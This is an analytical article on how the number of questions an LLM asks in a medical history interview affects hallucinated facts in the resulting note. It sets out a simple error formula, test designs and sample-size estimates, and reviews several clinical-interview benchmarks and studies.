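Asking more questions can both reduce and increase hallucination. A model that has asked about allergies has the patient's answer to record, so it is less likely to invent one. But it can distort that answer, and the conversation is now one exchange longer.

### A formula for the two effects

Suppose a clinician needs *M* facts about a patient and the interviewer asks about *n* of them. Let *f* be the chance that it invents an entry for each fact it did not ask about, and *d* the chance that it distorts each answer it receives. (These letters are unrelated to the *f* and *d* in the earlier formula for correcting a model judge.) The expected number of hallucinations in the note is

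*f*(*M* − *n*) + *dn*

Each added question removes *f* expected inventions and adds *d* expected distortions, so the total falls as *n* rises only if *f* exceeds *d*. If the interview needs 20 facts, with *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.02, going from 5 questions to 15 halves the total from 1.6 to 0.8. With *f* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.1, the same change doubles the total from 0.8 to 1.6. These values are only illustrative.

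The chance of distortion may also grow as the conversation gets longer. In the table, *f* stays at 0.1 and *d* is 0.004*n*, so *d* is 2% in a 5-question interview and 8% in a 20-question one.

| Questions asked | Expected inventions | Expected distortions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

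The total is lowest at 12 or 13 questions, when *d* is only about half of *f*. The total starts to rise that early because a longer conversation increases the risk of error for every answer, including those the model would have recorded correctly in a shorter one. A test needs at least three lengths, because a tester who compared only 5 and 20 questions would find no difference and miss the lower total between them.

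It is uncertain whether *d* grows with length. In *HalluHard* (2026), a multi-turn test, the hallucination rate per turn rose during conversations about medical guidelines but fell during conversations about coding. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance on six writing and problem-solving tasks dropped by an average of 39% when models received the details over several turns instead of all at once. But the models often assumed missing details early and then relied on them, which resembles filling a gap more than distorting an answer. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) objects that those conversations had only six turns and that the study did not compare different lengths.

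*f* depends heavily on the definition of hallucination. For GPT-4o in the psychiatric study by Shi and colleagues, *f* is about 0.57 if every unsupported answer counts as a hallucination, but only 0.03 if correct guesses are excluded. If *d* is 0.1, more questions would reduce hallucination under the first definition and increase it under the second.

The formula also doesn't account for errors that cause other errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations about math problems in which a detail the model invented in one turn persisted for several more turns and led to a wrong answer.

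### When the count and the rate disagree

The number of hallucinations per interview can stay the same while the rate per recorded fact falls. If *f* and *d* are both 0.1, the expected number is 2 however many of the 20 facts the interviewer asks about. After 5 questions, the note contains 5 answers and an expected 1.5 invented facts, so the 2 hallucinations make up 31% of its 6.5 facts. After 15 questions, it contains 15 answers and an expected 0.5 invented facts, so they make up 13% of 15.5 facts.

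A developer who published only the rate could say that more questions had cut hallucination by more than half, although the clinician would still find two bad entries in each note. The count and the rate can also move in opposite directions. In the example where *d* grows, going from 12 to 20 questions raises the count from 1.38 to 1.60 but lowers the rate from 11% to 8%.

The count measures danger better, because a single false allergy can harm a patient no matter how many correct facts surround it. But the count doesn't reflect the nine extra correct facts in the 15-question note when *f* and *d* are both 0.1, so a tester should publish both figures.

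### Why existing interviews can mislead

Comparing interviews by many models can't show whether asking more questions changes the number of errors, because the models also differ in other ways. This would be the easiest study to do, but its results would be hard to interpret. In *TeleMedBench*, for example, GPT-6-Astra asked for an average of 13.5 pieces of information per consultation and made a misleading or harmful statement about medicine in 0.2% of consultations. Qwen3.8-Max asked for 23.1 and did so in 8.8%, and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash asked for 26.7 and did so in about 54%.

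These errors are about medicine rather than the patient, but the comparison has the same problem, because the models differ in ability as well as in how much they ask. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 14.4 pieces of information and made such errors in about 24% of consultations, while Claude-Opus-5 at its highest reasoning setting asked for 24.2 and made them in about 8%. *TeleMedBench* warns that the pattern across models does not show that questioning causes errors, partly because longer replies may contain more medical claims.

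Comparing interviewers of different ability can also make asking fewer questions look better. On 60 difficult cases in *MedRoundsQA*, resident physicians averaged about 7 turns and got 48% of the diagnoses right, while five models averaged about 12 turns and got 27% right. The physicians presumably did better because they chose better questions, not because they asked fewer.

Studying a single model removes differences in ability between models, but a model that decides when to stop will tend to ask more questions in some cases than in others. In *MedRoundsQA*, easy cases often contained one telling clue, and most models reached the diagnosis within a few turns of finding it. Hard cases required them to combine several weak signs. If hard cases also produce more hallucinations, long interviews will seem to cause hallucination even when the extra questions reduce it, as in this fictional set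 of 200 interviews.

| | Short interviews with a hallucination | Long interviews with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Hard cases | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All cases | 16 of 100 (16%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Long interviews do better on both easy and hard cases but worse overall, because most of them deal with hard cases. A model that ends interviews early on hard cases would instead make long interviews look better than they are. Sorting cases by difficulty helps only if the tester can measure the right kind of difficulty. The difficulty labels in *MedRoundsQA* agreed with physicians' majority judgement 88.9% of the time, but a case that is easy to diagnose may still involve a long list of medicines that is hard to record.

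### A randomized test

The tester can solve both problems by setting the number of questions instead of leaving it to the model. One model interviews each simulated patient three times, with limits of, say, 5, 12 and 20 questions, in random order. If the tester can use a case only once, they assign its limit at random.

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest existing design. The team ran 66 primary-care cases through four versions of Qwen3-14B and a commercial symptom checker. The same person played a given patient for every system, and the order of the systems rotated. Three physicians then checked which relevant facts each interview had covered, using transcripts identified only by random numbers. Every version of the model had a 15-turn limit, so the study can't show the effect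 of length, but a tester could keep most of the design and vary the limit.

**The number of questions.** The software should keep the interview open until the model has asked its full allowance of questions, because models given only a maximum often stop before reaching it, as they did in *MedRoundsQA*. *MeDxAgent* (2026) made a similar change to a system for diagnosis by conversation. The system normally stopped once it was at least 95% confident in a diagnosis, but one experiment removed that rule and ran every consultation for 20 turns. The tester also needs to allow only one question per message, because the model could otherwise ask several at once.

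Testers should tell the model its question limit in advance. Thawinwisan and colleagues did not tell theirs. With a detailed prompt but no reasoning mode, the model covered 77% of the relevant facts about the complaint but only 7% of those about family history, which came late in the prescribed order. With reasoning turned on and the same limit, it covered 98% of the family history. A test with a hidden limit therefore partly measures whether the model reaches the later topics in time.

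The model should fill in the same note form after every interview, with the same instructions for topics that never came up. Otherwise, a short interview may produce a short note with few entries to get wrong. The instructions could also determine the result. If the form lets the model mark information as not mentioned, as the final one in the CREOLA study did, *f* may be close to zero, and more questions could then reduce omissions but barely reduce hallucinations.

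Each limit is worth testing both with and without permission to write "not asked". If permission alone removes most hallucinations, it is an easier remedy than a longer interview.

Reviewers who label errors in the notes should not know which question limit an interview had. Identifying interviews by random numbers is not enough, because the length of a transcript can reveal the limit. A partial solution is to show reviewers single entries from all the notes in mixed order, each with the transcript passages that mention its topic. If a model does the labeling, clinicians should check it by labeling a random sample of its work at every limit, because a model that misses more errors in long transcripts will make long interviews look safer than they are.

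Reviewers should also record whether the interviewer had asked about the topic of each hallucination. The number of inventions divided by the number of topics not asked about estimates *f*, and the number of distortions divided by the number of answers estimates *d*. The tester can then see why the total changed and whether *d* grows as interviews get longer.

Some interviews will end early despite the rules. The tester should keep them in their assigned groups, because regrouping them by actual length would let case difficulty affect the comparison again.

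Running two batches with the same limit is also useful. Any difference between them must be due to chance, so it shows roughly how large a difference between limits has to be before it means anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no meaningful effect, so that failing to find a difference in a small, noisy study isn't taken as proof that there is none.

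### How many interviews the test needs

Suppose 20% of interviews contain a hallucination under the low limit, and the tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 10% under the high one. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of interviews *N* in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average:

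*N* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power. With shares of 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.15, and

*N* = (0.990 + 0.420)² / 0.10² ≈ 199

The test therefore needs about 200 interviews per group, or 400 for two limits. Smaller differences and rarer errors require many more.

| Share of interviews with a hallucination | Interviews per group |
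|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 10% | About 200 |
| Falls from 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | About 2,300 |
| Falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | About 9,400 |

Severe fabrications in *TeleMedBench* are about as rare as the errors in the last row. Its 579 public cases are too few to show whether questioning halves their rate, so a test of question count should also include ordinary unsupported facts. Small sets of cases have the same problem even when errors are common. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* ran the same 53 patient profiles with limits of 16 and 24 exchanges to compare diagnosis and coverage. A test with two separate groups of that size could detect an effect on hallucination only if the share of affected interviews fell from 20% to about 3%.

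Interviews that stop early also weaken a test. If a fifth of the interviews in the high-limit group stop too early to gain anything from the extra questions, the expected fall shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the test needs about 330 interviews per group. Comparing three limits also raises the number needed, because a false result is more likely across three comparisons than in one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard correction for this. At the strictest threshold it would apply here, a test that needed 200 interviews per group would need about 265.

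Using the same cases under every limit makes differences between limits easier to detect. Comparing results case by case removes the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). If the outcomes of the same case under two limits have a correlation of 0.3, about 140 cases, each with one interview per limit, are enough to detect the fall from 20% to 10%.

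Repeating each interview also helps, because a model may hallucinate in one run and not in the next. In Miller's worked example with 198 test items, going from one run per item to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeated interviews do not replace new cases. If twenty patients are interviewed ten times each, treating the 200 interviews as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is. In one reading test that Miller analyzed, where many questions shared the same passage, the correct margin of error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

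## What studies of question count have found

No published study appears to have both varied how many questions a language model asks a patient and counted the unsupported facts that followed. *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared interviews of 10 and 20 questions but measured only diagnosis. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) counted hallucinations but let each model decide how many questions to ask. The Kyoto University study by Thawinwisan and colleagues, AIPatient Arena by Niu and colleagues, and *TeleMedBench* add indirect evidence.

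| Study | Did the researchers vary the number of questions? | Did they measure hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Thawinwisan and colleagues | No, every interview had a 15-turn limit | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, 10 or 20 | No |
| Masuda and colleagues | No, each model chose, up to 20 | Yes, as a count for each model |
| Niu and colleagues | No, each model chose, up to 15 turns | Only in a score that also includes omissions |
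| *TeleMedBench* | No, each model chose | Yes, severe fabrications in the dialogue and errors in the written output |

### Coverage under a fixed limit

Thawinwisan and colleagues measured coverage across 66 cases, which is relevant because the model might fill the gap left by each missed fact. They did not report the number of questions in each interview or any hallucinations.

The four versions of Qwen3-14B differed in their prompt (minimal or detailed) and in whether reasoning was on. The minimal prompt told the model to interview a patient, ask one question at a time and stop when appropriate. The detailed prompt also set the order of topics. The symptom checker used fixed multiple-choice questions.

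| System | Average coverage | Interviews with a repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, reasoning on | 72.3% | 4 of 66 |
| Minimal prompt, reasoning on | 60.5% | 3 of 66 |
| Detailed prompt, reasoning off | 59.8% | 7 of 66 |
| Minimal prompt, reasoning off | 54.0% | 10 of 66 |
| Symptom checker | 51.1% | Not counted |

The detailed prompt alone raised the weakest version's coverage of the history by about 6 points, and reasoning alone raised it by about 6.5. Together they raised it by 18 points, more than the sum of the two. The limit was always 15 turns, so a model can cover much more of the history without a higher limit. The interviews may still have differed in length, because a model could stop early.

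The formula for expected hallucinations gives a rough idea of how much this gain could reduce them. Suppose a clinician needs 20 facts, the model invents an entry for 10% of the facts it misses, and it distorts 2% of the answers it gets. The note would then contain about 1.1 hallucinations on average at 54.0% coverage and about 0.8 at 72.3%. These error rates are illustrative, and the study can't confirm them because the physicians graded the interview transcripts, not notes based on the transcripts.

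The transcripts would suit such a test because the six volunteers who played the patients had no medical training and were told to answer "unknown" to most questions the case did not cover. A researcher could have a model write notes from the transcripts and then count the unsupported entries, but the full transcripts are not public. Thawinwisan and colleagues list both conversation length and hallucination-related errors as subjects for future work.

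Each repeated question used a turn on something the patient had already answered clearly, so the number of questions is an imperfect measure of how much an interviewer has learned. The counts are too small to rank the four versions with confidence, and one researcher did all the counting.

### Going from 10 questions to 20

Sun and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that varied the number of questions while keeping the model the same, so differences in ability between models can't explain its results. They built simulated patients from the records of a hospital in Hangzhou and of intensive care units in Boston, and tested each system on 2,500 cases from each source. One language model played the patient, and another asked 10 or 20 questions and then produced a ranked list of likely diseases.

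The researchers' own system adds two small neural networks to Qwen 2.5, an open language model. One network chooses the next question about the patient's symptoms, and the other estimates the probability of each disease. The researchers trained both networks on hospital records. The table shows how often this system ranked the correct disease first or in its top five.

| Patients | Measure | 10 questions | 20 questions |
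|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Correct disease ranked first | 50% | 51% |
| Hangzhou | Correct disease in the first five | 81% | 84% |
| Boston | Correct disease ranked first | 31% | 32% |
| Boston | Correct disease in the first five | 56% | 58% |

Doubling the number of questions from 10 to 20 produced about one more correct first choice per hundred patients. Sun and colleagues report that no model improved significantly, and suggest that 10 questions may be enough for an initial diagnosis. Their claim of no significant improvement is slightly too strong for the list of five diseases, because chance alone would rarely produce a rise from 81% to 84% with 2,500 cases. But that gain is small for ten more questions per patient.

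Many of the other models did worse with 20 questions than with 10. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may hallucinate more in long conversations, and cite related work that observed this, but they did not count hallucinations. A model could also do worse without hallucinating, by overlooking an early answer or giving too much weight to an irrelevant one.

The simulated patient is another possible cause. The researchers checked whether the symptoms that came up in the interviews were in the patient's record. For Qwen 2.5 without the added networks, 17% of the symptoms from the Hangzhou interviews and 20% of those from Boston were missing from the record. For the researchers' own system, the figures were 18% and 23%. Sun and colleagues think ambiguous or invented answers from the simulated patient could explain these extra symptoms. If the share stays the same, an interview that brings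 out more symptoms also brings out more false ones, even if the interviewer records every answer correctly.

This check used only the 10-question interviews. Repeating it at 20 questions would have shown whether the share of false symptoms grows with length.

The researchers' own system may have handled long interviews better because it converts the conversation into a fixed list of findings at each turn, and its disease network uses that list. The other models worked from the conversation itself. Using a list may help with the diagnosis but not keep hallucinations out of the note. In the CREOLA study, notes that GPT-4 wrote from an extracted list of facts contained far more hallucinations than notes it wrote directly from the transcript.

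Hallucination could also have changed while the diagnostic score stayed nearly constant. The extra questions may have brought out both useful facts and false ones, with opposite effects on the diagnosis. Luo and colleagues found that patients who invented facts reduced accuracy more than patients who withheld them, so a few false facts could cancel out a larger number of true ones. An invented answer such as "no drug allergies" would not change any of the figures in the table.

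The choice of questions seems to have mattered at least as much as their number. Qwen 2.5 ranked the correct disease first in 34% of the Hangzhou cases when it used its own interviews, and in 37% when it used the 10-question interviews conducted by the researchers' system. The share of cases with the correct disease in its top five rose from 56% to 63%. Both gains were larger than those the researchers' system got from asking ten more questions. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a long interview.

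### Question counts in the Japanese stroke benchmark

Masuda and colleagues wrote ten fictional cases in Japanese, nine involving a stroke or an aneurysm and one an ordinary headache. One neurosurgeon played every patient and graded every model. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, one item at a time, and then wrote a medical record. In a second phase, it proposed tests and treatment. The history and the actions were worth 50 points each. The researchers tested nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026, running each case once per model.

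Models that asked more questions tended to get better history scores. Across 16 models and eight non-emergency cases, the correlation was 0.648, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This excludes GPT-5 and o3, whose question counts were incomplete. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. It also comes from comparing different models, not from varying how many questions the same model asked.

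Hallucination is only one of several faults that can lower the history score. The grader deducted five points for each item in the record that contradicted the patient's answers, and also deducted points for medical jargon, for leaving out past illness or medicines, and for a clearly wrong diagnosis. The 18 models produced 33 hallucinations. Even if they lost five history points for every one, the loss would be 165 of the 9,000 points available, or less than 2%, so the correlation provides very little evidence about hallucination.

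The benchmark also counts hallucinations separately for each model, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Model | Tested | Average questions, non-emergency cases | History score, all ten cases | Hallucinations, all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 20 | 48.8% | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 16.5 | 49.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Few | 58.6% | 1 |

The model that asked the maximum number of questions hallucinated as often as one that asked few. But the hallucination counts are too small to rule out a relation between the number of questions and hallucination. A model that averages 1.5 hallucinations per ten cases would often produce none in one run and three in the next. The counts also cover the whole encounter, so they may include hallucinations about tests and treatment that are unrelated to the interview. They also include the two emergency cases, which the question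 averages leave out.

The definition may also hide the harm of asking too few questions. Masuda and colleagues define hallucination as unsupported false information, so a guess that turns out to be right does not count. If a model stopped early and filled the gaps with guesses that were usually right, as GPT-4o's were in the psychiatric study, it would get a low count even though its record contained many unsupported facts.

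The nine 2025 models produced 27 hallucinations, about 0.3 per encounter, and the nine 2026 models produced 6, about 0.07 per encounter. OpenAI's o3 produced 9 of the 27, but without it the total still falls from 18 to 6. A separate category, which combines repetitive loops with replies the model filled in itself, fell from 13 to zero. This is reasonable evidence that newer models invent less, but it isn't evidence about the effect of questioning, because the two groups consist of different models. The question count for o3, the model with the most hallucinations, is also missing, so o3 can't be included in any comparison of question counts and hallucinations.

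Masuda and colleagues conclude that the quality of the questions matters as well as the number. They suspect Gemini 3.1 Pro of premature closure. Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.6, by contrast, asked many questions but had modest scores.

In an emergency, asking more questions can do harm. In one of the two emergency cases, the patient may need a clot-dissolving drug at once, and in the other, the patient has bleeding in the brain and a blocked airway. The prompt included an instruction to end the interview promptly in such situations, and the grading took timing into account. Qwen3-Max scored 61.0% on the history in the other eight cases, which implies that it earned no history points in either emergency. It may have kept asking questions for too long, but it also made critical treatment mistakes in both emergencies.

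### Interviews that brought out enough information

Niu and colleagues instead selected consultations that contained enough information to support the correct diagnosis, with GPT-5 as the judge. Depending on the model, between 298 and 332 of the 442 consultations met this standard. They then compared the twelve models on the 190 cases in which all of them had met it.

Every model scored higher on diagnosis in these cases than in the full set, by 0.15 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.5 rose from 3.55 to 3.81, for example, and Baichuan-M2 from 2.98 to 3.13. Scores for choosing and justifying medicines changed little, by −0.02 to 0.08 points. Niu and colleagues conclude that incomplete questioning explains some of the diagnostic errors, but that treatment planning depends on other abilities, such as recognizing when a drug is unsafe.

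The comparison probably overstates the benefit of good questioning. Nobody assigned some interviews more questions than others, and cases in which all twelve models found enough information were probably easier than average, so the models might have scored better on them anyway. The diagnosis score also depends partly on whether the conversation supported the correct diagnosis, so selecting only conversations that passed this check may have raised the score automatically.

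Niu and colleagues do not report fabrications for the 190 cases, so the comparison does not show whether better-informed models invented less. They did calculate how the eight parts of the assessment correlated across individual consultations, including one that scores coverage of the history and one that scores the summary for inventions and omissions. No correlation exceeded 0.13 in either direction, so consultations that covered more of the history did not have much better or worse summaries.

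That correlation could miss an effect of coverage on hallucination, although a strong effect in either direction might have left some sign. Fewer inventions and more distortions could cancel each other out. The summary score also combines inventions with omissions, and a model that has learned more in an interview has more to leave out. Finally, the calculation pools twelve models, all limited to 15 turns, so a relation within one model might not show in the combined result.

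### Questions and fabrication in *TeleMedBench*

*TeleMedBench* has the widest range of interview lengths. Grok-4.3 asked for an average of 7.6 pieces of information per consultation, and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash asked for 26.7. Severe fabrications in the dialogue were rare across the whole range.

MiniMax-M3.1-Flash asked the most questions and is the only configuration whose hallucination rate does not round to zero. Its rate of about 1% amounts to between three and nine of the 579 consultations. It also made many errors about medicine, so general unreliability is a more likely explanation than the number of questions. The rates for the other 35 configurations are too close to zero to show whether hallucination is related to question count.

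Errors in the orders, referrals and final note are common enough for a comparison. Across the 36 configurations, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.49 between the number of pieces of information a model asked for and the share of its consultations with such an error. This is weak evidence that longer questioning makes the written record worse, because the correlation depends heavily on MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, an outlier on both measures. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.26, which chance could easily produce among 35 configurations. There are also clear exceptions. Gemini-4-Argon asked for 19.3 pieces of information and had almost no errors, while Qwen3.8-27B asked for 14.4 and had errors in about 6% of its consultations.

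Comparing the same model at two reasoning settings removes some of the differences between models. In three cases, changing the setting also changed the number of pieces of information the model asked for by at least two.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Pieces of information asked for | Consultations with an error in the orders, referrals or note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | High | 20.2 | 4% |
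| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Max | 17.3 | 3% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | High | 21.8 | 4% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | Max | 24.2 | 4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | High | 16.3 | 15% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Max | 18.3 | 20% |

Claude-Opus-5 asked for more at the higher setting without making more errors. The difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is within the variation between scorings, because three rescorings of its consultations at the "high" setting gave an average of 3.2%. Only GLM-5.3-Flash changed much, asking more questions and making more errors at the higher setting. Its tool calls also failed less often at that setting, where 62% of consultations had no failed call, compared with 36% at "high". More of its orders and notes may have gone through as a result, giving the judge more text in which to find errors. The reasoning setting also affects how a model writes, so even this comparison can't show that the two extra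 questions caused the difference in errors.

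## How to choose the questions and when to stop asking

Besides raising the question limit, a designer who wants fewer invented facts can change how the interviewer picks each question, when it stops, and what it does with an unclear answer or a topic it never reached. Researchers have tested these choices mainly by measuring diagnostic accuracy, which can improve even when the history still contains invented entries.

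### Deciding whether to ask or to answer

A model that controls the length of its own interview repeats the same steps at every turn:

1. It reads everything the patient has said and considers the possible diagnoses.
2. It estimates how confident it is that it could give the right diagnosis now.
3. The software compares this estimate with a threshold.
4. Below the threshold, the model asks another question and returns to step 1 with the reply. Above it, the model stops and answers. A maximum number of turns ends the interview if the model never becomes confident enough.

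Li and colleagues tested several versions of this procedure in *MEDIQ*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The results are now mainly of historical interest. They first let each model choose between asking and answering. The models usually answered at once, and their accuracy averaged 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they got the same opening information and could not ask questions. Part of the drop came from the conversations themselves. When the researchers removed GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewrote the rest of the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

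A separate confidence step worked better. In the best version, the model wrote its reasons and then rated its confidence on a five-point scale, and the software averaged three such ratings. Li and colleagues report a relative gain of 22.3% over the simple version. In their main results, GPT-3.5 rose from 42.2% to 50.2%, a gain of 8 points, or about 19%. With the full record, it reached 55.8%.

Raising the confidence threshold made the interviews longer and more accurate. When the researchers instead set the same number of questions for every patient, accuracy eventually fell as that number rose. Extra questions therefore seem to help most when the model asks them in cases it is unsure about.

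Li and colleagues did not measure whether the interviewer invented facts, and a confidence threshold alone can't prevent that. If the model assumes a symptom the patient never reported, the assumption may raise the model's confidence and end the interview sooner.

Stopping too early remained common in later models. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) let six models ask for history and examination findings and then order tests. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only two requests for history or examination findings per case. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 23% of cases, compared with 61% when it had all the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.4 such requests and got 35% right, compared with 69%.

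Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap across 15 models and 468 cases. Each model could make up to ten requests for information, one at a time, and accuracy was on average 12.75 points lower than when the model was given the full case. In many of the cases that a model got fully right only with the full case, its diagnosis after asking questions was wrong rather than vaguer but in the right family, so the models evidently did not become more cautious when they had less information.

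### Choosing the question that best separates the diagnoses

One way to choose a question is to calculate its *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, where *p* is the probability of each diagnosis:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose a man has chest pain, and the interviewer considers angina and acid reflux equally likely. The entropy is then 1 bit, the maximum for two diagnoses. The percentages in this table are illustrative.

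| Question | "Yes" if angina | "Yes" if reflux | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come on when you climb stairs? | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Does it ever wake you at night? | 50% | 40% | 0.01 bits |
| Are you allergic to any medicines? | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |

Half of such patients would answer "yes" to the question about stairs, which would raise the probability of angina to 80%. The other half would answer "no", which would lower it to 20%. Either way, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits. The interviewer should ask about stairs first.

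*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer built on this principle. It lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions that could favor one of the less likely diagnoses over the leading one, and one meant to uncover a disease not on the list. For each question, the model predicts how the list would change after a "yes" and after a "no". The system scores the questions by combining information gain with two other terms, which favor questions that separate unrelated groups of diseases and keep the search broad. It asks the question with the best score and updates the probabilities from the reply.

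The researchers ran 469 cases with a simulated patient and Llama 3.3 70B as the interviewer. *MedClarify* was 5.7 points more accurate than an interviewer that chose its follow-up questions without such a calculation, and it asked slightly fewer questions (8.96 against 9.81). The benefit was smaller with GPT-5.1, a stronger model, at between 1.2 and 2.3 points depending on the set of cases.

The formula can overestimate information gain because it gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, however likely each answer is. Suppose 10% of patients with angina have a certain sign and no patient with reflux has it. The true information gain from asking about it is 0.05 bits, because 19 out of 20 patients would say "no" and leave the interviewer almost as uncertain as before. The formula gives 0.50 bits, well above the gain for the question about stairs. The other two terms in the score may reduce this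 error, but they don't correct it directly.

Wong and colleagues measured accuracy, not hallucination, and their method could make some hallucinations more likely. If drug allergies are equally common with both diagnoses, asking about them doesn't help tell the two apart, so an interviewer that chooses questions only to reach a diagnosis would skip the question. The note will still have a field for allergies, and the model could fill it with an invented answer.

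Combining several questions into one is another risk. One printed example combines questions about a positive pregnancy test, pain on one side, and a missed period, and the simulated patient answers "yes". A real patient might mean only the missed period, but the note could then record all three as facts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed clear yes-or-no replies, which real patients often don't give.

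### Stopping when the history is complete

A confident diagnosis is also a poor sign that the history is complete. *MedClarify* stops after ten turns, or earlier if the leading diagnosis has a probability above 97% or is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next. In the chest-pain example, three "yes" answers, each as informative as the one about stairs and independent of the others, would raise the probability of angina to 98.5%. The interview would then end without covering medicines, allergies or smoking.

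Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, added a second condition. Their system searches a patient's record instead of questioning the patient. It may stop only when the entropy of its list of diagnoses is low enough and it has opened a large enough share of the record's sections. Both requirements loosen as the search goes on, so that it doesn't continue forever.

In one case of intestinal bleeding, a small model tried to stop after a misleading negative scan. Its entropy was 1.16, just above the limit of 1.15, and it had opened only 35% of the sections. When the software made it continue, it reached the correct diagnosis, Meckel's diverticulum (a pouch in the bowel wall), whereas without the check it stopped with the wrong answer.

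Across three sets of 100 cases, the stopping rule raised GPT-5.2's accuracy without answer choices by 4 or 5 points, which is only a few cases in each set. Zeng and colleagues say the benefit depends on the model and the data. They did not count invented facts.

The idea is still useful for interviews with patients. The record's sections would become the headings of the history, and the interviewer could finish only after asking about every required heading. In the earlier formula for expected hallucinations, this would reduce the number of facts the interviewer has not asked about, which are the ones it can invent.

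### Coverage does not simply follow the number of questions

In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much information different models gather from a similar number of questions. Their benchmark, MAQuE, has about 2,800 simulated patients who may be vague, forgetful or upset, and who reveal at most three facts per turn. Interviews were limited to ten rounds. GPT-5 then made a diagnosis from each transcript, so differences in accuracy reflect the interviews rather than the interviewing models' diagnostic ability.

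| Interviewer | Average questions | Coverage score | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.1 | 0.226 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 0.288 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 8.7 | 0.302 | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.374 | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.7 | 0.385 | 66.2% |
| UltraMedical | 10.0 | 0.225 | 54.0% |

Among the five general-purpose models, those that asked more questions had higher coverage. But UltraMedical, a medical model, asked twice as many questions as DeepSeek-V3 and covered no more. The information Gemini 2.5 Pro collected in fewer than seven questions supported almost as many correct diagnoses as the information GPT-4o collected in nearly ten. The coverage scores come from a model judge's ratings on a five-point scale, so a score of 0.385 does not mean that a model covered exactly 38.5% of the facts.

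In MAQuE, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a checklist that told it to collect demographic details, symptoms, medical history and examination results before ending the interview. The model asked more questions, but its coverage score fell from 0.395 to 0.350. In the Kyoto study by Thawinwisan and colleagues, a detailed prompt raised coverage. The MAQuE checklist may have been too general, or ten rounds may have been too few to work through it. Designers should test a checklist with the model and round limit that the clinic will use.

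MAQuE's low coverage scores show how much information an interviewer would be missing if it had to write a full note after ten questions, but MAQuE doesn't include a hallucination rate.

### Following up an unclear answer

Some of the questions an interviewer needs are about topics already raised. Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, with 45 real patients at a walk-in clinic in the Toronto area. (This group did not write *MEDIQ*.) They randomly assigned each patient to a fixed questionnaire, a GPT-4 chatbot or a chat window in which a medical professional secretly typed the messages. All three had the same 15 questions to cover, but the chatbot and the professional could reword them and add their own.

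The professional followed up 9 of 15 unclear replies, and GPT-4 1 of 20. Of the replies that lacked detail, the professional followed up 15 of 19 and GPT-4 8 of 26. The follow-ups nearly always produced a satisfactory answer, whoever asked them. They also took little time, since the professional's conversations averaged about 18 turns and GPT-4's between 15 and 16.

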